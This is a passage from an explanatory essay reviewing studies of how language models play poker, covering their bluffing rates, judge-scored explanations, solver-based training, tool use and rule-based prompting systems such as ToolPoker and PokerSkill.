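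Qwen2.5-3B made a cruder mistake when it held 10♥ 2♣ in the big blind and described the hand as a "suited connector", which means two cards of the same suit and neighbouring ranks. It then raised, and one reason it gave was that it would see the opponent's cards if the opponent called.

Lin, Dai and colleagues present the Qwen hand as an example of a contradiction, in which the model judged folding best but raised anyway. But the printed explanation recommends a raise, so GPT-4o's fold is the better example. It also isn't clear that Qwen should have folded, because the big blind had to call two chips to win six, and a call needed to win only 25% of the time to break even. The printed prompts for both hands also mistakenly state that each player receives exactly one private card, then list two, which may have caused some of the confusion.

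### Scoring the explanations

Three judges, all running GPT-4.1-mini, scored each trace from 0 to 2 for each flaw, with 2 meaning the flaw was absent. For the factual score, the judges also received winning chances from a calculator. In the table, "principles" is the score for reasoning from odds and ranges instead of rules of thumb, and "consistency" is the score for acting as the explanation recommends.

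| Model | Leduc: principles | Leduc: facts | Leduc: consistency | Limit: principles | Limit: facts | Limit: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.53 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 1.03 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 0.95 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.88 |

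Every model scored highest on consistency. A model would score 1.85 if 17 of its 20 traces fully supported the action and three partly did, so contradictions like GPT-4o's seem fairly rare. Even Qwen2.5-3B usually did what its explanation recommended, and flaws in the explanation were a bigger problem than failure to follow it.

o4-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, was far ahead on principles, but this didn't clearly help it win. In limit Hold'em it lost about as much on average as Qwen2.5-72B, though matches of 100 hands are too noisy to rule out a real difference in skill.

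The scores depend heavily on the judge. Lin, Dai and colleagues report that it agrees closely with human judgement, but they publish no human ratings of the models' traces. They checked it on 20 explanations in the style of a professional, produced with help from GPT-5, and it gave all of them full marks. A judge that rewarded any professional-sounding text would also have passed this check. People had earlier scored a small set of good, medium and poor traces, but the researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until it reproduced those scores, so that set is not an independent test.

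Lin, Dai and colleagues also had GPT-5 rescore one set of traces, and its scores were close to GPT-4.1-mini's. Those traces came from a model with access to a solver, and both judges gave them nearly full marks on everything, so the match is weak evidence of how closely the judges would agree on a mediocre explanation. GPT-4.1-mini also judged its own traces, and gave them the highest factual score in Leduc.

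Another result suggests that the score for principles partly measures style. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 explanations that GPT-5-mini had written for a solver's actions, then trained it further with rewards. Its score for principles in Leduc rose from 0.95 to 1.93, higher than o4-mini's, while its factual score rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. The researchers had selected the training explanations using the same three scores, so the model had learned from text that this kind of judge rated highly.

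In one hand, the trained model held a queen with a king as the public card, and could check, raise or fold. It wrote that the equilibrium strategy was to call with probability 1.0, cited regret tables in support, and answered "call", although there was no bet to call. The explanation matches the action, so the hand should earn full marks for consistency under the judge's instructions.

None of these scores measures bluffing separately or can establish that an explanation caused the action that followed it. Sobotka and colleagues tested the link between estimates and actions more strictly, in simple games with two actions. They asked each model how often a fixed opponent chose each action, then calculated the best reply to the model's own estimate. That reply would have earned more than the model's actual play. Llama 3.1 70B captured only about a third of the possible gain over choosing at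 random. The gap between the best reply and actual play is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but reopened with three, the usual number for a poker player facing a bet.

### A model trained on forum posts

If models have learned the vocabulary of poker better than its logic, their training text is a likely cause. The most direct evidence comes from the pilot experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained an open Qwen model to predict posts from the Two Plus Two forum. The model learned to use terms such as range, blocker, equity and pot odds, and its explanations of single hands became more fluent. But when a decision called for a mix of actions, it often reduced the problem to a story about one hand. It relied too much on how strong the hand looked and did not consider how the rest of the range limits what a player can do with any one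 hand.

Such a story leaves out the other hands Ruth could hold when she bets the river with 7♠ 6♠. To decide how often to make that bet, she would need to know how many kings and other strong hands she would play the same way, and how many other missed draws she could bluff with.

Wang and colleagues assessed the model only qualitatively. They give no scores, sample answers or bluffing rates from the pilot, and they don't report the model's size or the number of posts. One author works for GTO Wizard, which sells solver-based training, and the paper argues for learning from solvers instead of people. The finding is plausible and fits the gap that Li and colleagues also describe between discussing poker and playing it reliably, but the pilot doesn't show how large the effect is.

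The experiment also didn't train the same model on an equal amount of text about solver frequencies, which would have helped separate the effect of the forum posts from the limits of the model. Zhuang and colleagues did train small models on solver answers, and some of them beat GPT-4 on similar questions. This suggests that the content of the training text matters a great deal. However, each of their questions allowed only one right answer, so they couldn't test mixing.

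Supplying the missing numbers isn't always enough either. Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 figures from the solver, including the hand's equity, for the ten-nine hand that it mostly folded. Its explanation then mentioned some effects of blockers but still treated the hand as one of the weakest in the range. The probability it put on folding rose from 88% to 91%, although the solver never folds this hand.

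### Why poker writing leaves out frequencies

Wang and colleagues point out that people choose which hands to write about and rarely discuss routine ones. A person who asks a forum "should I have bet here?" also wants a definite answer, and "bet 30% of the time" is hard to use after the hand is over and can't be checked against a single result.

Posts about poker hands can badly distort how often players bluff, because players choose which hands to write about. Suppose players reach the river with 100 weak hands, bluff with 30 and check the other 70. If they are five times as likely to write about a hand when they bluffed, they will write 150 posts about bluffs for every 70 about checks. About 68% of the posts will describe a bluff, although the players bluffed only 30% of the time. A model that learned its bluffing rate from these posts would bluff more than twice as often as the players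 did.

The language models studied so far have mostly bluffed too little. GPT-5.3 re-raised before the flop only with its best hands, and Livschitz found few deliberate bluffs at PokerBattle. The idea that models copy how often bluffs appear in stories does not explain this well.

Copying the *answers* people give would explain it better. People who have to recommend a single action will usually pick the most common one, and a player who always takes the most common action may never bluff, as with Ruth's 40 weak hands. Wang and colleagues note that cautious advice, such as calling instead of raising in a close decision, may well reduce immediate losses. GPT-5.3 called with almost every hand it didn't three-bet, which is roughly what a player who always followed that advice would do.

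In 2025, Nate Silver tested ChatGPT by having it narrate a whole poker game, an early case of a model producing poker as a story. The test is limited evidence that models have learned how poker sounds but not how it works, because narrating a game is a different task from playing one. The narrator chooses the cards and every player's action, so it has no opponent and nothing is hidden from it. It can also let a bluff succeed because that makes a better story. Mistakes in the narration may show that a model has trouble keeping track of the cards and the pot, but not how often it would bluff against an opponent whose cards it couldn't see.

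### Can a text predictor do more than imitate?

Behind many of these examples is a general argument that language models can't really play poker:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text.
2. Most text about poker consists of stories and advice about single hands, and rarely gives frequencies.
3. A model trained to predict text can only reproduce patterns from that text.
4. Its bluffs therefore copy the way people write about poker, and don't respond to the strategic situation.

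The claim about poker text is true of forums, but much solver output has also been published, such as charts for opening hands. A model won't necessarily use the available numbers, as GPT-4 showed by raising far too often on the button.

Printed numbers also can't cover the whole game. Wang and colleagues took more than 250 million decisions from a solver, covering only the flop and turn after five kinds of preflop betting. No collection of articles covers nearly that many. A model that plays well in situations nobody has written about must have learned something more general than the examples.

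The strongest reply is that predicting text well may require working out what the text is about. A model that has to predict the end of "4,817 × 36 =" can't rely on having seen the answer, so it does better if it can multiply. Similarly, a model that has to predict a strong player's next action in thousands of new hands does better if it can work out what a strong player would do, which may require some of the same calculation the player does.

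The reply has a limit, however, because training rewards accurate prediction of whatever the text contains, including the mistakes in a forum post. Learning to predict a solver's actions would push a model towards sound strategy, but a model that learned to predict stories about hands would be pushed towards telling such stories. The forum pilot is consistent with this.

Sobotka and colleagues provide some evidence that models calculate strategic quantities for games they can't have memorised. They gave their three models games with randomly generated prizes, where one player's gain was the other's loss, and no record of earlier play. A linear probe could estimate the equilibrium mix for both players from the models' internal activity better than simple guessing could. A similar probe that received only the raw numbers from the prompt did little better than chance. So the internal activity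 contained information about the equilibrium that a simple weighting of the prizes couldn't produce. That counts against the idea that a model can only repeat patterns from its training text, although the models didn't necessarily play the equilibrium. Foster's models often worked out the correct mix in writing but then chose a single action.

The description of training as imitation is also incomplete, because developers now train models further by reward. The model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, which can produce behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Specialised poker programs learned to bluff in this general way, without human examples. But a reward for solving mathematics problems doesn't directly teach a model how often to bluff, so whether such training helps in poker has to be tested.

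The match results suggest that something besides recall has improved. GPT-5.5 lost about a tenth as much to GTO Wizard AI as GPT-4 had, and GPT-5.4 lost far less with reasoning than without it. If a model were only repeating advice, reasoning should make less difference. Reasoning could still help such a model read its cards correctly or pick more relevant advice, so these results don't settle how models decide when to bluff.

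The argument fails if taken literally, because text predictors can learn to calculate and developers don't train them only on prediction. But a model may still get its habits from poker writing wherever calculation is difficult, as it is when choosing bluffs across a whole range. Some of the models' behaviour also depends on wording that has no strategic meaning. In the Kuhn poker games that Cheng and colleagues ran, for example, Qwen3 4B bluffed about twice as often in Arabic as in English.

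### Changing the words but keeping the game

A direct way to test for imitation is to remove the language of poker and leave the strategy intact. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this in *MEMO*. They had six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, play Kuhn poker against each other under five descriptions with the same rules: a gladiator's arena, a computer system, a spiritual retreat, a casual game night and a spy mission. But the cards were still J, Q and K, and the commands for betting and folding stayed the same.

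They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Six models make 15 pairs. Two rankings that agree on 12 pairs and disagree on three have a τ of 0.6, and a complete reversal has a τ of −1. The values varied widely between descriptions, and pairs of models often changed places.

Xie and colleagues conclude that small changes of wording can alter how models play, but the changes they tested weren't very small. The gladiator prompt called for "RUTHLESS tactical brilliance", while the spiritual one described folding as a form of wisdom. A model that bluffed more as a gladiator might have been following an instruction about style. The differences could also be due to luck, since the researchers don't report repeating the tournament with the same description to see how much the ranking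 varies by chance. They also don't report how often any model bet a jack.

Sobotka and colleagues renamed the cards in their larger version of Kuhn poker from the numbers 1 to 20 to the letters A to T. They also increased the bet sizes and, separately, changed the order of the information in the prompt. A probe could still extract information about an opponent's card with about the same accuracy. This suggests that the models' estimates of hidden cards don't depend on particular card names, but the researchers didn't report whether the betting changed. The prompt still introduced the game as poker.

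*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) uses a more thorough disguise for tic-tac-toe, a game without bluffing, changing the descriptions and moves but keeping the structure identical. The models played the disguised versions about as well as the original, and their remaining mistakes seemed to come from reasoning during the game, not from faulty memory. However, they often worked out from the rules that the game was tic-tac-toe and named it in their reasoning. Kuhn poker is famous enough among game theorists that a strong model might also recognise it in disguise and recall the published solution.

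No published study appears to have fully renamed a poker game and counted the bluffs. An experimenter could replace the cards with three numbered tokens and the actions with neutral words such as "commit", "hold", "match" and "withdraw". The names and their order would have to vary, because Sobotka and colleagues found that models in their two-action games favoured an action called "A" wherever it appeared in the list, while Foster's models favoured whichever action came first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in bluffing from one in three to one in six, the experimenter would need about 100 independent decisions with the lowest token in each version of the game. Asking the same model the same question 100 times would not be enough, because it might give the same answer every time.

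If the bluffs disappeared when the poker terms were removed, they probably depended on the language. If they remained, the model might understand the strategy or might have recognised the game. Changing the rules so that the lowest card wins, for example, would help to distinguish these possibilities. A strategic player would then treat the jack as the best card and bluff with the king, while a player following habit would keep betting kings for value.

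Changing the size of the bet gives an even clearer test, because the correct bluffing rate changes in a way few people would guess. In Kuhn poker, the pot is two chips and the usual bet is one chip. At that size, the second player should bet a jack one time in three after a check. With a bet of one and a half chips, the rate rises to 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, but with a bet of three chips it falls to zero. A three-chip bluff has to succeed 60% of the time to break even, but the first player can check every king without losing anything, so a player bluffing with a jack will face a king half the time and be called.

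A model that had memorised Kuhn's solution would bluff one time in three at every bet size. One that associated big bets with big bluffs would bluff most at three chips, and one that never bluffs would be right only at that size. A model that worked out the strategy would bluff somewhat more at one and a half chips and never at three. Since models rarely choose at random with the right probability, the experimenter should ask for the probability of a bet as well as the bet.

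## What training, tools and written rules change

Researchers have tried several ways to make language models play better poker. Each gives a model something its default prompt lacks, so an improvement suggests why the model plays badly without it. The model may not know what a solver would do, or it may misread the cards or the betting. It may also know the principles but apply the wrong one, as GPT-5.5 seemed to when it folded ten-nine partly because it would have to act first.

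### Training on a solver's answers

If models lack knowledge, training them on a solver's answers should help. Zhuang and colleagues trained three small open models on about 110,000 solved situations, 30,000 from before the flop and 80,000 from after it. After nearly six passes through the set, the best of them, Llama-3-8B, improved its exact-match score on PokerBench from 26% to 78%, compared with 54% for GPT-4. Gemma-2B, which has about a quarter as many parameters as Llama-3-8B, came close to GPT-4.

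Higher scores also meant better play, at least between versions of the same model. The final Llama won by 25 bb/100 against an earlier copy that had scored 66%, and by 51 bb/100 against a still earlier one that had scored 59%. Each match lasted 50,000 hands, over which luck typically shifts the result by only about 5 bb/100.

The final Llama then lost to GPT-4 by 22 bb/100. The match had only 1,000 hands, and luck alone could typically shift such a result by 25 to 35 bb/100, so the loss doesn't establish that GPT-4 was the better player. The hand records are more informative than the result.

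Before the flop, the training had worked. Llama re-raised with weak hands such as an offsuit king-ten as well as with strong ones, while GPT-4 re-raised only with its very best hands. After the flop, Llama struggled with donk bets. GPT-4 made a donk bet in 15 of the 60 hands where it had not been the last to raise before the flop, and it won all 15. A solver seldom makes this bet, and both players were assumed to follow the solver in the training situations, so Llama had hardly any examples of how to respond. Llama seems to have learned the solver's answers without much of the reasoning behind them. A player who understood that reasoning could have worked out a reply from the pot odds and the opponent's likely range.

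Llama was also passive after the flop. On the river it bet or raised 0.13 times on average, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4. Zhuang and colleagues judge that GPT-4 was too aggressive and Llama too cautious. The training answers may be partly responsible, because they give only the solver's most common action and leave out its occasional bluffs. The examples also came from six-player tables, while the match had only two players, and players should play many more hands in a two-player game.

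For *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) first trained a language model on 320,000 decisions by high-stakes players of Spin & Go, a three-player online format. They then trained it by reward on 270,000 solver-generated hands. The finished model matched the solver in 78% of decisions, by a tolerant measure. Over 30,000 two-player hands against Slumbot, it won 13.4 bb/100 with a 95% margin of error of 12.9, so its true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 26 bb/100. The model also used a simple added rule for deep stacks, so the win may not be due to training alone.

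The model trained on forum posts learned from what people wrote about poker, while SpinGPT learned from what strong players did, and then from a solver. Human data may be more useful when it records every decision, including routine ones. It's hard to say how much the human decisions contributed without results for SpinGPT before its solver training.

### Sounding like a professional

After Dai and colleagues had trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate professional-style explanations, they added a second stage, in which the model played and received a reward for each decision, based on the solver's regrets. An action's regret, *R*(*a*), is a running total of how much more the action would have earned than the strategy the solver was using. The reward compares this with the regrets of all the available actions:

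reward(*a*) = (*R*(*a*) − average regret) / standard deviation of the regrets.

The researchers also trained versions that left out one part of this method. The table compares them in Leduc Hold'em. "Principles" is the score from 0 to 2 for reasoning from odds and ranges. The last column gives the average result of four 100-hand matches against the specialised programs.

| Training | Principles | Average result |
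|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | −73 |
| Solver rewards only | 0.94 | −59 |
| Explanations, then rewards for winning chips | 1.89 | −112 |
| Explanations, then solver rewards | 1.93 | −45 |

Learning from the explanations doubled the score for principles, regardless of what training followed. But the version that then trained on its winnings lost more than the untrained model, and more than a player who folds every hand. A model can evidently learn to write like a professional while playing worse than before. Luck could explain the smaller differences in the last column, but it is less likely to explain the fall from −73 to −112.

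The full method worked better in Kuhn poker. Over 400 hands against the same kinds of program, the untrained model lost 144 chips and the trained one won 21. This gap is far larger than luck would normally explain, but the game has only twelve situations to learn.

The reward could also discourage bluffing. If each action's score stays fixed, a model gets the most reward by always taking the highest-scoring action, so the reward doesn't encourage it to bet a jack one time in three. Matching the solver's mix would require a reward that depends on how often the model takes each action.

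### Letting the solver choose

Dai and colleagues then built ToolPoker, a system that gives the model access to a solver. The model begins its reasoning, queries the solver, and receives the solver's action along with figures such as its own equity and the opponent's likely range. It then finishes its explanation and gives an action. The training again had two stages. The model first trained on examples that already included the queries, then received rewards for matching the solver's action, using the right format and calling the tool successfully.

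| Opponent | Leduc Hold'em | Limit Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | +11.5 | +60.5 |
| DQN | +18 | +63 |
| DMC | +1 | +61.5 |
| CFR+ or DeepCFR | −3 | −5 |

In these matches, the model plays the solver's strategy. If it copied that strategy perfectly, it would break even on average, because its opponent is a similar equilibrium program. Dai and colleagues attribute the small losses in the last row to occasional failed queries, but luck could easily produce them over 100 hands. The model's explanations earned nearly full marks, partly because it no longer had to estimate the numbers in them.

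ToolPoker is therefore weak evidence about what a language model understands. If it bluffs at the right rate, that is because the solver chose the rate. But one comparison does provide evidence about the model itself. A version that learned from the examples but had no reward training played poorly, even though it had seen how to use the solver. It had learned the form of a good answer but did not reliably take the solver's action.

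### Advice for one situation at a time

Li and colleagues think the best models already know enough. These models can explain pot odds, blockers and ranges when asked. During play, however, several principles bear on the same decision, and the model bases its choice on the wrong one. Li and colleagues call this the "decision-binding problem". For example, an ace with no pair may be good enough to call a possible bluff after one sequence of bets but worthless after another.

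Their system, PokerSkill, does much of the sorting before the model decides:

1. An ordinary program reads the cards and the betting. It puts the private hand into one of 23 classes, describes the board and matches the betting to one of about 60 cases, such as a player who has bet the flop and turn, been called twice, and now faces a check on the river.
2. The program picks out the advice for that case from a library written by experienced players. Before the flop, this is a table of hands to play. Afterwards, it is a set of general principles with notes on the particular board, hand and betting.
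3. The program estimates how much more betting the hand can stand and lists the reasonable actions.
4. The model chooses an action and an amount, and the program checks that the choice is legal.

The third step uses two budgets, one for attack (betting and raising) and one for defence (calling). Each bet uses up part of a budget:

remaining budget = starting budget − total weight of the bets so far.

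Larger bets use up more of the defence budget, with a half-pot bet counting for about 0.85 and a pot-sized bet for about 1.25. Suppose Carl holds A♣ 9♣ on the river, with K♠ 9♦ 4♠ 2♥ J♦ on the table. His pair of nines starts with a budget of 2.2, less 0.2 because a queen and ten would make a straight. Ruth's two half-pot bets use up 1.7 of the remaining 2.0, so he can still call. If she had bet the whole pot on the river, the total would have been 2.1, and the rules would have favoured a fold. The budget makes the model take bet size into account when deciding whether to call, even if it never calculates the pot odds.

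The attack budget also helps decide which hands to bluff. Ruth's flush draw on the flop has a budget of at least three bets, while a hand with no pair and no draw has a budget of one small bet at most. Most bluffs before the river should therefore come from hands that can still improve. On the river, a player who isn't facing a bet may bluff with any hand that can't win a showdown, whatever its budget. The model therefore has to decide for itself when to bluff with these hands on the river, which is the round where the correct share of bluffs is easiest to state.

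The advice for that round is to bluff with cards that block the opponent's strong hands but not the hands that would fold. The earlier betting should also be consistent with a strong hand. The prompt adds a formula, bet/(pot + bet), for the share of the range that should be bluffs, but this formula gives the number of bluffs per value bet. For a pot-sized bet it gives one half, while the correct share of bets is one third. Another line of the prompt correctly recommends two value bets for every bluff.

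The rules also advise that a hand with no chance at showdown has "nothing to lose by bluffing", although a failed bluff loses the bet. A model that took this advice literally would bluff with every missed draw, because the advice applies to one hand at a time and nothing in the system counts how many other hands the model would bet the same way.

### A bluff with five-four

Li and colleagues print one hand in full. GPT-5.5 holds 5♣ 4♣ in the big blind and re-raises, and its only stated reason is "GTO range table". The flop is 7♠ 6♥ J♣, which gives it a straight draw, and it bets 5 big blinds into a pot of 18. The turn is 6♣, and the model checks, which is the only action the program lists.

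The river is 9♥, so the draw has missed. The program offers a large bluff, a small bet or a check. GPT-5.5 bets 21 into a pot of 28. The reasons given in its output are that the hand can't win a showdown and that the opponent's check on the turn makes many strong hands unlikely.

The explanation doesn't mention blockers, although the prompt includes advice on them. GPT-5.5's two clubs make it less likely that the opponent was drawing to a club flush and missed, and an opponent who had missed would probably fold. This counts against the bluff, just as Ruth's spades counted against hers. The bet may still be correct, but the paper doesn't give a solver's answer for the hand.

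### How much the rules helped

Each match was against GTO Wizard AI and lasted at least 5,000 hands. Results are in mbb/hand and adjusted for luck. The margins are those Li and colleagues report.

| Player | Default prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Extra High | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| The rules with no model | | −132 ± 19 |

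GPT-5.5's loss fell by more than half, to 5.7 bb/100. Luck is unlikely to explain its gain or Claude Opus 4.6's, even if the margins are standard errors rather than 95% intervals. Claude Opus 4.7's gain is less certain.

The rules alone scored −132, exactly the same as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together did much better. This suggests that the model made useful choices among the actions on the list, but the player with no model always took the first action. In the five-four hand that was the large bluff, so this player would presumably have made it whenever the situation arose. Its score reflects the rules applied without any judgement, and a more sensible way of choosing might have done better without a language model.

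The improvement fits the idea of a decision-binding problem, because the model itself didn't change. But PokerSkill changed several things at once by reading the cards for the model, supplying preflop tables, recommending bet sizes and removing poor options. Li and colleagues write that the tables supply frequencies missing from the models' own knowledge. This bears directly on bluffing, because GPT-5.3 hardly ever re-raised with a weak hand before the flop, whereas GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill did so by looking up the answer. Reading the cards for the model probably contributed less to the gain, if GPT-5.5 confuses suits as rarely as GPT-5.3 did.

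The matches also can't show whether the rules corrected how often the models bluffed, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't punish opponents for bluffing too often or too rarely. The models could still have bluffed with too many of their missed draws.

### Showing the model where the line falls

Wang and colleagues gave models advice drawn from a solver. They first trained a decision tree on the solver's decisions. Each branch uses at most five quantities, such as the strength of a draw or a hand's equity compared with the rest of the range. Each path ends in a single action, and the tree represents a mixed strategy by splitting a hand's probability among the paths.

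To explain a hand, the method finds other hands in the same public situation that the solver plays differently. It then looks for the branch where the hands' paths separate and turns the difference into a written rule. The model gets the comparison hands and their solver strategies, but not the solver's strategy for the hand being explained. Each comparison hand's strategy must differ from that withheld strategy by an L1 distance of at least 0.20, so the model can't do well by copying one.

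The table gives the average results for eight model configurations.

| Help given | L1 distance to the solver | Probability on the wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.211 | 32% |
| Figures from the solver | 0.256 | 38% |
| The hand's path through the tree | 0.173 | 26% |
| The path and the contrasting hands | 0.100 | 15% |

The second row is the most surprising. A good player would want to know the hand's equity and expected value, but giving the models these and other figures made their predictions worse, so missing information is only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't tell which figures mattered and may have used them to support an overly cautious reading.

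The contrasts corrected GPT-5.5's mistake with ten-nine on the 8-6-5 flop. In them, the solver always folds J♣ 4♣ on that flop but never folds Q♥ 9♥ or J♣ 7♣. The model's probability of folding ten-nine fell from 88% to zero. It predicted a call 59% of the time and a raise, the bluff it had left out before, 41% of the time, close to the solver's 63% and 37%.

The contrasts improved the predicted mix of actions as well as the choice of the most likely one. In 230 cases, a model picked the solver's most likely action with no help, with the path alone and with the contrasts. Even in these cases, adding the contrasts to the path reduced the distance to the solver's mix from 0.125 to 0.076. But of the 342 predictions that were right about the most likely action without help, about one in five were wrong after the model saw the contrasts.

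Some of the averages are based on few answers. With the contrasts, at their high settings, GPT-5.5 gave a usable answer for only 29 of about 100 hands and Gemini-3.1 Pro for only 15. The main result doesn't depend on these averages, because the average distance also fell in the five configurations with almost complete answers, from 0.209 to 0.106.

A more serious limit is that the method needs the solver's strategy for the target hand to choose the comparisons, so the choice may reveal something about that strategy. A model also couldn't use the method in a live game without a solver. Wang and colleagues present it as a tool for analysis.

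The improvement was similar in a small version of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game in which players make claims about hidden dice. The average distance fell from 0.174 to 0.105, so the benefit isn't confined to poker or its vocabulary. The raw figures did no harm in this game, perhaps because they were simpler. They left out the value of each action, and each player had only six possible hands.

### Writing a program that bluffs

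In Husky Hold'em Bench, by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, a language model writes a program that plays the hands. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models write competing software, uses the same poker engine for one of its contests. The engine handles the cards, legal actions and betting, so the model can concentrate on strategy.

Having a model write a program to play its strategy avoids some of the usual mistakes. A program won't confuse a six of spades with a suited six, and it can calculate the pot odds exactly. It can also draw a random number between 0 and 1 and bet when the number is below one third, which models find hard to do on their own. But the model still has to choose how often to bluff, and "bluff 30% of the time" for every bet size is a bad strategy even if the program follows it exactly.

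The stronger models wrote balanced or aggressive programs, but those labels don't give the share of bluffs among the programs' bets. A researcher could easily measure that share by running each program on thousands of river hands, changing only the bet size, and counting how many bets were bluffs. Reading the code would also show whether the program took bet size into account.

### Knowing, reading and applying

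The studies best support a mixture of missing knowledge and misapplied advice. Small models improved greatly when Zhuang and colleagues showed them a solver's answers, so they had lacked something they could learn. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the best models did worse when given extra figures and better when given an explanation of which differences mattered, as expected if they had trouble applying information. But the explanation also contained the solver's answers for similar hands, so it supplied new knowledge.

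A variation on PokerSkill could separate these causes by having the model write its own advice for each of the 60 betting cases in advance. The program would then show it the relevant piece during play. This advice should help almost as much as the experts' did if models already know enough, and much less if they lack the knowledge in the experts' tables and budgets. Another version, in which the program only described the cards, would show how much misreading them hurts play.

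None of these studies appears to have measured how often a model bluffs at each bet size before and after receiving help. Zhuang and colleagues came closest in actual play, by checking which hands each model re-raised before the flop and counting all bets and raises after it. Wang and colleagues have more detailed data, because each prediction includes a probability of betting or raising with a known hand, but their published averages combine bluffs with every other action. They could add up those probabilities for weak hands to find out whether the untreated models bluffed too little and whether the contrasts brought the total closer to the solver's.
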